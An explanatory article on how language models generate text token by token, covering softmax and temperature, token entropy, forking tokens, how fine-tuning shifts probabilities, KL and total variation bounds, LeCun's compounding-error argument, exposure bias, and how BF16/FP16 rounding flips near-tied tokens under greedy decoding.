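# How small probability changes and forking tokens redirect the text a language model writes

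## How does a language model write, and what can one changed token change?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, usually words or pieces of words and sometimes punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Most current chatbots and coding assistants work this way.

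Every token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it, so one different choice can lead to different later choices. A change in the probabilities that is too small to notice at any single step can therefore still alter a long text. Whether it alters anything a reader would care about depends largely on where in the text the change falls.

### The generation loop

The text available to the model at a given step is the prefix: the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The network converts the prefix into a long list of numbers, and a final layer compares this list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's raw score, which researchers call its logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to any particular total. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about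 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. At $T = 1$ the temperature has no effect. The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives the example of a customer-support assistant responding to a message about a refund. The assistant can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. For simplicity, each action counts as one token and the vocabulary contains no others. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to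 about 19.13. Looking up the order therefore has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7%. The table shows the other probabilities, as well as the results at a lower and a higher temperature.

| Candidate token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
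| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits before softmax converts them into probabilities, so the leading token gets most of the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps, which spreads the probability more evenly. Temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates.

The software still has to pick a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, which here is looking up the order. Under sampling it picks at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. At $T = 1$ the piece for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.637 and the piece for escalating the case runs from 0.637 to 0.839, so a dart that lands at 0.70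 escalates the case. The assistant does something other than look up the order in about 36 runs out of 100. Many systems also delete the least probable tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities, which keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text.

The loop adds the selected token to the prefix and repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that once generation has begun, the user's prompt is simply the first part of the sequence. The model's own earlier words, including any that are wrong, enter the calculation in the same way as the user's. The ordinary loop has no step for deleting a token, so a model can write a correction later, but the original text stays in the prefix.

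A trajectory is one complete generated text, a single path through the possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, although the model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability.

Suppose further training raises the logit for escalating the case in the refund example from 1.35 to 1.55 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of escalation rises from 20.2% to about 23.6%, and that of looking up the order falls from 63.7% to about 61%. Greedy decoding still picks the same token, but under sampling, about three or four runs in 100 now take a different action. If the two leading logits had been almost equal at the start, a much smaller change would have been enough to reverse their order and change the greedy choice.

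### Token entropy

Some steps leave much more room for variation than others. Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is at a given step:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The formula multiplies each token's probability by its natural logarithm and adds the products, and the minus sign makes the total positive. The unit is the nat. The entropy is 0.056 nats when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and 0.693 nats when two tokens have 50% each. The four-way distribution in the refund example has an entropy of 0.96 nats at $T = 1$, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. Entropy is a property of a position in a text rather than of a word, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next.

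At least in mathematical reasoning, a language model is nearly certain of the next token at most positions. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, write solutions to competition problems, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of them, which in a choice between two tokens corresponds to a probability of roughly 99.9% for the likelier one. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, a little less than that of a fair coin. Low-entropy tokens were often the ends of words, fragments of code or parts of formulas, which the preceding text largely determines. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy. These figures come from one model on one kind of task, and may well be different for stories or casual conversation.

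A high entropy means that several continuations are likely. It does not reveal whether they lead to different places.

### Base models and fine-tuning

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a developer trains the network to predict the next token in on the order of trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning is any later training that starts from the resulting weights. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, usually one that has only been pretrained.

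Three methods of fine-tuning matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example texts, such as questions with good answers, and raises the probability of each token in the examples given the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate them.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write its own attempts at a task and rewards those whose final answer an automatic check finds correct. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, for example, sampled 16 attempts at each question. The check looks at the result and gives no verdict on individual tokens.
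- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning.

RLVR and DPO often include a constraint that keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the one training started from. The standard way to compare the two models is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

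All three methods change the model's weights, and therefore its next-token distributions, but not the generation loop. If a fine-tuned model and its base model are given the same prompt and pick tokens the same way, any difference between their texts must start as a difference in the probabilities at some position.

### Different wording and different results

Two runs from the same prompt can differ in their wording, which is text divergence, or in their final result, which is outcome divergence. Depending on the task, the result may be the answer to a sum, a refusal to help or the ending of a story. Text divergence does not imply outcome divergence, since two correct solutions to an equation may share almost no sentences.

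A single token can change a model's answer to a question about the British head of state. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, imagine a model that begins its answer by writing the current year. If it writes "2021", its reasoning leads to Queen Elizabeth, who was then on the throne, and if it writes "2024", to King Charles. The rest of the reasoning can be sound in both cases. The example is an illustration and was not among the seven tasks on which they tested GPT-3.5.

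Suppose a model gives "2021" a probability of 40% and "2024" a probability of 60% (these numbers are invented), and someone samples 100 continuations from just before the year. About 40 will name the Queen and about 60 the King. This tally is the outcome distribution at that point. Once the text contains "2021", almost all of 100 new continuations will name the Queen. A token is a forking token if replacing it with another probable token substantially changes the outcome distribution.

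The example also shows why the end of a text is a poor place to look for uncertainty. By the time the model reaches the monarch's name, the year is already in the prefix, and nearly all the next-token probability is on one token. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the final answer can have a probability near 100% even when an earlier step could easily have gone the other way.

Replacing "current" with "present" in the same sentence changes the wording but not the year or the monarch. Pang and colleagues found a similar case when they trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact. At one position, the leading candidates were "company" and "company's". A test based on entropy marks this position as a fork because both candidates are likely. Pang and colleagues regard this as a false alarm because the two candidates are equivalent here. They prefer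 to generate several continuations from each candidate and compare the final answers.

The amount of text that changes also doesn't reliably predict how much the result will change. In another example from Hydari and Iqbal, a data-analysis assistant could write a database query that selects only "active" records, or one that selects both "active" and "pending" records. The text of the two queries is almost identical, but they return different data.

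Bigelow and colleagues expected most of the tokens a model is likely to sample in a text to change only its wording, but they also expected some forks in places where a reader would not look for them. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will obviously differ from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Less obviously, "in a" and "in the" could also lead to different kinds of story if the model associates one phrase with holidays and the other with science fiction.

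### Many small shifts, or one at a decisive point

A change in a model's probabilities can alter the finished text in two ways. It can be small and spread over many positions. If fine-tuning makes formal words slightly more likely throughout, hardly any single word will show it, but a text of several pages will read differently from what the base model would have written. The change can also fall on a position where the outcome is still open, as when the model writes "2024" instead of "2021" and gives a different answer by changing one token.

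The routes can also combine. Even if leaving the original path is improbable at each token, the chance that it happens at least once grows with the length of the text. Bigelow and colleagues found that in most of GPT-3.5's texts, the risk of a different outcome built up slowly from token to token, while in some, a few tokens accounted for sharp jumps.

A token that redirects the text need not have been improbable before. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The researchers weakened the part of the model's output that favours frequent tokens. In one school mathematics problem about a birthday party, the original model followed the words "There are 4 friends" with a comma, and its solution left out the host. After the adjustment, the next word was "invited", and the solution included the host and reached the correct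 answer. Decoding was greedy in both cases, so chance played no part. The original model had already ranked "invited" second or third, and a modest change in the scores was enough to put it first. The paper gives three such cases as illustrations, which do not prove that the one token caused the whole difference or show how common the effect is.

Fine-tuning seems to do something similar on a larger scale. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with RLVR. The team took solutions written by the trained versions and calculated what the base model would have predicted at each position from the same prefix. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other, yet the trained versions were much better at competition mathematics. The team also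 let the base model write and inserted a small fraction of tokens from a trained version. Most of the text still came from the base model, but its results rose towards those of the trained version. SFT changed many more positions in the same kind of comparison, so the pattern does not hold for every form of training. Where it does hold, we still need to explain why fine-tuning that alters so few of a model's choices can change its whole output.

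## How do small changes in probability add up over a long text?

The probability that a model writes a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens written after some prompt:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

If the first token has a probability of 50%, and the second has a 20% probability given the first, the model begins with this pair in 10% of runs.

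Small changes multiply in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning makes each of the 1,000 tokens in a text 1% likelier, for example by raising a probability of 50% to 50.5%. The whole text becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. It is still unlikely ever to appear, because if each token had a probability of 50% before fine-tuning, the whole text had a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Such increases matter when they apply to a large group of similar texts, such as all the formal replies to a letter. The probabilities of all possible texts still add up to 1, so other texts lose whatever probability this group gains.

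Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. A token that becomes 1% more likely gains 0.00995 nats (units of natural logarithm), so 1,000 such tokens gain 9.95 nats, making the whole text about 21,000 times more likely.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how far the summed log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens drift from their true values. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they used a GPT-2 model as an artificial language in which they could calculate every probability exactly. They trained other models on a million sentences from it and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The trained models gave the new sentences too little probability overall. Some shortfall was inevitable, because no model can, on average, give a language's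 sentences higher log-probabilities than the language itself does. But the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, and the models gave too much probability to sentences the researchers had corrupted.

### Measuring the distance between two models' texts

KL divergence applies to whole texts as well as to single tokens. For two models $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

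where the sum runs over all possible texts. In words, take the texts that $P$ writes, work out how many times likelier each one is under $P$ than under $Q$, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it.

The divergence between whole texts is the sum of the divergences at the individual tokens. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state this standard result, the KL chain rule, together with the two inequalities below. For a text of $n$ tokens:

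$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At each position, both models predict the next token from the same prefix, and the average is over the prefixes that $P$ writes. If their predictions differ at only one position, only that position contributes to the total. The text after it may turn out completely different, but this adds nothing as long as both models assign the same probabilities to the next token after any given prefix.

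KL divergence is hard to interpret because it has no upper limit, whereas total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) defines total variation distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities for every possible text. It equals the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any one event, such as "the answer is 42" or "the text contains the word *however* more than ten times". It also measures how easily someone could tell the models apart. If each model was equally likely to have written a given text, the best possible guess about which one wrote it is right with probability $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the distance.

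Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. With KL divergence in nats, it reads

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

A small KL divergence over the whole text therefore guarantees that no event becomes much more or less likely. At 0.02 nats, no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer rules out any change.

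The data processing inequality applies when the same procedure reduces each model's text to a result, such as its final answer. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions of results is at most the KL divergence between their distributions of texts, because discarding information can't make the models easier to tell apart. The divergence between results can be much smaller than the divergence between texts.

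### Ten thousand shifts that leave the answer alone

Imagine a very long text with 10,000 places where the model chooses between two equivalent words, such as "present" and "current", and gives each a probability of 50%. Fine-tuning raises the first word's probability to 51% in every place. The choices are independent, and nothing else in the text depends on them.

If a text contains 10,000 independent choices between two words, and a new model raises the first word's probability from 50% to 51%, each choice adds about 0.0002 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 2 nats. The original model uses the first word about 5,000 times per text and the new model about 5,100 times, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both cases. Guessing the model by whether the count is above or below 5,050 is right 84% of the time, and the total variation distance between the two models' texts is about 0.68.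 With only 100 choices, the averages are 50 and 51, the standard deviation is about 5, and the distance is about 0.08, so the best guess is right only 54% of the time.

Length has made an invisible shift easy to detect, but the answers in these texts are exactly as they were.

Most of the changes cancel out. Raising the first word's probability from 50% to 51% makes it 2% likelier and the second word 2% less likely. A text that used the first word all 10,000 times would become about 10⁸⁶ times likelier, but the new model almost never writes one. A typical text from the new model, with 5,100 uses of the first word and 4,900 of the second, becomes only about 7 times likelier. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 2, which is the KL divergence over the whole text.

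Two runs can differ in wording far more often than one would expect from the distance between the models. In the dart-throwing picture of sampling, suppose both models receive the same darts. At each choice they pick different words only if the dart lands in the 1% of the line that the two models assign to different words. Over 100 choices this happens at least once in 63% of pairs of runs, even though the total variation distance is only 0.08. Ji and colleagues prove that the distance between two models' texts is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token. That sum is 1 here, so the bound can be very loose. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.10.

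### One shift at a fork

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem in 1,000 tokens. At one position it chooses between two methods. The first leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The model picks the first method in 30% of runs, so its overall success rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the first method to 70% and changes nothing else. The success rate becomes 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. The KL divergence is 0.34 nats at the fork and zero at the other 999 positions, so it averages 0.00034 nats per token.

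In the synonym example, the average divergence was 0.0002 nats per choice, so a developer who looked only at averages would see two tiny changes of similar size. The total divergence was about six times as large as in the other example, yet the answers did not change at all. This is a problem for any constraint on the average KL divergence from a reference model, which RLVR often uses, because it limits how much the model changes but not where it changes.

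The inequalities set a minimum divergence for a given change in outcome. If we label each solution only "correct" or "incorrect", the divergence between the two success rates is about 0.16 nats. This is below the 0.34 nats between the texts, as the data processing inequality requires. No fine-tuning could raise success from 41% to 69% with a smaller divergence than 0.16 nats over the whole text. Over 1,000 tokens, that minimum averages only about 0.00016 nats per token.

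The effects of several forks can compound. Suppose a solution requires ten correct decisions, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, given that it got the earlier ones right. It succeeds in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of runs. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 90%, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising each probability by an eighth therefore more than triples the success rate. The total divergence is about 0.37 nats, close to that of the single fork.

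The effect depends on how the task combines the decisions. If the task required only one correct decision out of ten, the model would already succeed in more than 99.9999% of runs, so the same improvement would make no visible difference.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

If every token has to go right, length works against the model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this since at least 2023 to argue that current language models are a dead end. In slides for a seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025) defines $e$ as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Assuming that errors are independent, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens is correct is

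$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. To get all 1,000 tokens right in 90% of runs, a model would need an error rate no higher than about 1 in 9,500. According to *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, LeCun described the problem in his slides as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture.

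Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct but questions whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from, particularly in systems where a verifier checks the model's work. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded part of this in a 2024 interview. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself, LeCun called independence a strong assumption.

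Independence is actually more than the argument needs. By the product rule, the probability that a text never leaves the set of correct answers is

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

where $e_t$ is the probability of leaving at token $t$ for a text that has not left before. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level for the whole text. If $e_t$ is 1% for the first 100 tokens and zero afterwards, the probability of a correct text stays at 37% however long the text becomes. The crux is therefore how the risk changes as a text gets longer.

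A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and corrects itself two lines later can still reach a correct answer, if a solution with a corrected slip counts as correct. In that case $e$ covers only the mistakes that the model never repairs, and it may be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. Researchers have to measure how often models repair their mistakes, because this can't be calculated from the formula.

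A related version of the argument starts from the observation that generated text drifts away from the kind of text the model trained on. One commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that unfamiliar text need not be incoherent or untrue. The 10,000 synonyms are an extreme case, because they change the wording greatly without changing the answer.

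### Bounds from imitation learning

Older theory from imitation learning describes how fast errors can grow, without assuming that they are independent. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Pretraining and SFT do the same with text, where the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token.

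During training, a language model predicts text from prefixes taken from existing texts, but when it generates text, the prefixes come from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A self-driving car that has drifted towards the edge of the road may be in a situation missing from its training recordings, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. A language model with a strange sentence in its prefix could be in a similar position.

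Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a program is trained to imitate an expert, its number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $\epsilon$ be the program's average probability of a mistake per step in situations the expert would encounter, and $T$ the number of steps. In the worst case, the program never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong, so an early mistake can lead to up to $T$ wrong steps. The first mistake could happen at any of the $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $T^2\epsilon$. If the program always returns to situations the expert would encounter, the expected number is about $T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of 0.1%, the two figures are 10 and 0.1.

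These bounds limit the number of mistakes, while LeCun's formula gives the chance of making none. If each step has only one right action, the program faces the same situations as the expert until its first mistake. Exposure bias therefore has no effect on that mistake, but it does affect how much damage follows.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) describe when error grows more slowly. One condition is recoverability, which they measure by the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this loss stays small however long the task is, a program can keep the growth linear by practising and having the expert label the situations it gets into. DAgger is the best-known method of this kind.

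Their main result is that behaviour cloning often avoids quadratic growth without such practice. The program has to train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train on this loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the upper bounds grow with length as follows:

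| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed maximum | No growth | Linear |
| Maximum reward grows with length | Linear | Quadratic |

A language model uses the same weights at every position, so the left-hand column applies. A task that rewards only the final answer belongs in the first row. The table does not fully apply to language models, because human writers don't always continue a text in the same way. For experts who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the maximum reward grows with length, unless a condition similar to recoverability holds.

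Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction that the loss does not grow with length. In a simulated walking task the loss did not depend on length, and in an Atari game it fell slightly as the game got longer. In simplified text-generation experiments it was largely independent of length, although the team describes these results as more nuanced.

All these favourable results assume that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the case where it cannot, for example because a small model has to imitate a larger one. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions. In the worst case, next-token prediction picks a model whose error exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that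 grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The same holds for any method that minimises a sum of losses at individual tokens. One method avoids this growth but requires too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues do not measure how far any current language model is from this worst case.

### A test on GPT-2

Older models showed clear signs of accumulation. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tested the smallest version (117 million parameters) of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one up to a total of 512 tokens.

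They used another GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on the same articles, as the standard for correct predictions. The error at a position was the KL divergence between this reference model's prediction and GPT-2's. They measured it once on prefixes from the articles and once on prefixes GPT-2 had written. If errors did not accumulate, the total error would be the same for both.

The model made larger errors on its own text, and the excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total error grew nearly quadratically. The excess depended on how the software picked tokens. It was 39% for ordinary sampling, 25% for sampling at temperature 1.2, and 70% for beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and continues the most probable ones. For greedy decoding, it was 61% in the results table but over 70% in a caption.

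Greedy decoding also produced the most repetitive text. In one example, the model repeated a sentence about breaking a naval blockade until it reached the length limit. About 90% of the four-token sequences in the greedy texts were repeats, compared with 19% under ordinary sampling and 3% in human text.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, barely reflected the accumulation of errors, because it is calculated on human text and the model never has to build on its own output. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

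The error grew quadratically, as in the worst case, but was far smaller. An excess of 61% means that the total error was about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, while the theoretical ceiling over 512 tokens is a factor of 512. The exact figures are also uncertain because the reference model was another GPT-2 trained on ordinary articles, and its predictions after ten copies of the same sentence are a doubtful standard. The link between accumulated error and repetition rests on a comparison of a few decoding methods, which doesn't establish that one causes the other. Arora and colleagues also cite work from 2019 which found that language models can recover on their own.

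### Do errors concentrate at a few tokens?

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to LeCun's formula on the grounds that tokens do not all carry the same risk. They divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a remainder that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. Each group has its own error rate:

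$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They expect the error rate of the ordinary tokens to approach zero as context accumulates, so that reliability depends mainly on the key tokens.

Concentrating errors in key tokens does not by itself prevent exponential decay, which depends on how the number of key tokens grows with length. The following table uses invented numbers. It starts from a text of 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, with an error rate of 1% for key tokens and zero for the rest. The last three rows correspond to the possibilities Arbuzov and colleagues consider.

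| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None (the number is fixed) | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, because even a book-length argument requires only a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. As evidence that key tokens are rare, they cite the share of the text that these tokens make up. In one study of natural text, about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and studies that tried to change a model's decision by altering its input found shares of 5% to 10%. If the share stays constant as texts get longer,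 the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, only slower.

They also point to majority voting, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that uniform errors could not produce a gain this large. But voting could help even if LeCun's formula held exactly. If a model were right in 37% of runs and its wrong answers were scattered over many different values, the correct answer would still win the vote. The improvement shows that errors vary from run to run, which is consistent with both accounts.

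Arbuzov and colleagues mention that models can write long, coherent texts and correct themselves along the way, which is better evidence against a constant risk. They acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings, and that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on a single benchmark. It is also unclear whether the tokens in the 9% figure are the ones that decide a result. For example, a character's surname in chapter 20 depends on chapter 1, but getting it wrong may not change the ending.

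## What happens when rounding error alone flips one token?

Under greedy decoding, a language model should write the same text every time it gets the same prompt. But a different chip or number format changes the rounding inside the model, which shifts the logits slightly. Occasionally the shift is enough to give a different token the highest logit. This amounts to a natural experiment, because the model and prompt stay the same, the disturbance is tiny, and nobody chose where in the text it would take effect.

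### How rounding changes the logits

Most models run on 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the older 32-bit format, FP32. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, which uses 10 bits for a number's digits and 5 for its scale, and BF16, which uses 7 for the digits and 8 for the scale. BF16 therefore covers a wider range, but its numbers are further apart. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by 0.125 and neighbouring FP16 numbers by about 0.016.

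Suppose two tokens have exact logits of 20.03 and 20.05. FP16 rounds them to about 20.031 and 20.047, so the second token stays ahead. BF16 rounds both to 20. The software then breaks the tie by a fixed rule, which may pick the first token.

The order of additions also matters. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078, the next BF16 number after 1. If the computer adds them to 1 separately, each is too small to round the total up, so it stays at 1. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of prompts in the same batch. Users of an online service may therefore get different answers to the same prompt because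 of other people's requests, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

### Why only near-ties flip

Rounding shifts every logit at every step, but it changes the greedy choice only if a competitor gains more on the leading token than it was behind. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write this condition as

$$\Delta z(v)-\Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1)-z(v)$$

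where $v_1$ is the leading token, $v$ is a competitor, $z$ is a token's logit in one format and $\Delta z$ is the change in that logit when the format changes. For the runner-up, the right-hand side is the top-two margin, the gap between the two highest logits.

In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between BF16 and FP16 typically changed a logit by about 0.026, and the difference between two logits by about 0.037. A change of that size can easily erase a margin of 0.02 between two logits, but not a margin of 5.

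Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama in both formats on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the texts differed on 59. The median margin at the first differing token was about 0.00001, which is in effect zero, because the two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 in 30 of the 59 cases. At matched steps in the problems where the texts agreed, the median margin was about 5.9, which makes the leading token about 365 times as probable as the runner-up.

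The margin determined which steps flipped, since the errors inside the network were no larger where the texts diverged. Just before the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into logits, the distance between the BF16 and FP16 values averaged 1.02 in the diverging cases and 1.14 in the others.

Some of the numerical error had built up while the two runs' text was still identical. To save time, a model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, and these results contain rounding errors of their own. When Du and colleagues recalculated the critical step from the text alone, without either run's cache, 25 of the 59 disagreements disappeared.

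### How often the texts diverge

Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49% to 100% of GSM8K prompts produced different texts in the two formats. The table shows the share that stayed identical, token for token, before and after a repair that recalculates the final layer in FP32 wherever the margin is below 0.001.

| Model | Identical texts | Identical after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 51% | 59% |
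| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 41% | 63% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

Repeated runs in the same format were identical, so the differences did not come from hidden randomness. The last row is a poor example of a near-tie because converting that model to FP16 produced unstable and sometimes invalid values inside the network, a larger disturbance than ordinary rounding.

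In the models outside the Qwen family, the median first difference came between 34 and 50 tokens into the text. The text after that point could differ considerably. Of the 59 diverging pairs from TinyLlama, 24 differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

Du and colleagues expected more of the longer texts to diverge, because longer texts should offer more chances for a near-tie. They tested this on 50 harder problems from MATH-500, where TinyLlama's texts averaged about 600 tokens instead of about 170. If the risk per token had been the same as on GSM8K, about 4% of the texts would have stayed identical, but 44% did, slightly more than on GSM8K. The problems were different and the sample was small, but the result does not fit a constant risk per token. Part of the reason might be that small models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and repetition leaves few near-ties.

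### What a small repair can and cannot fix

The repair acted at only about 1% of steps, yet raised TinyLlama's share of identical texts from 41% to 63%. Recalculating only the top two logits worked as well as recalculating the logits for the whole vocabulary, which is good evidence that most of these flips involved only two tokens.

Recalculating more in FP32 did not always improve agreement. When Du and colleagues used FP32 for the final layer at every step, agreement was 60%. It fell to 44% when they also used FP32 for the normalisation step just before that layer. They suggest that a partial repair also changes numbers at steps that were safe, which creates new differences later. Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 gave 88% agreement. The remaining differences came from the stored weights, which BF16 and FP16 had already rounded differently.

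The benefit also depended on the chip. For Qwen2.5-3B, the repair added 3 percentage points on one type of NVIDIA GPU, 14 on another and 20 on a third.

### Different texts with the same result

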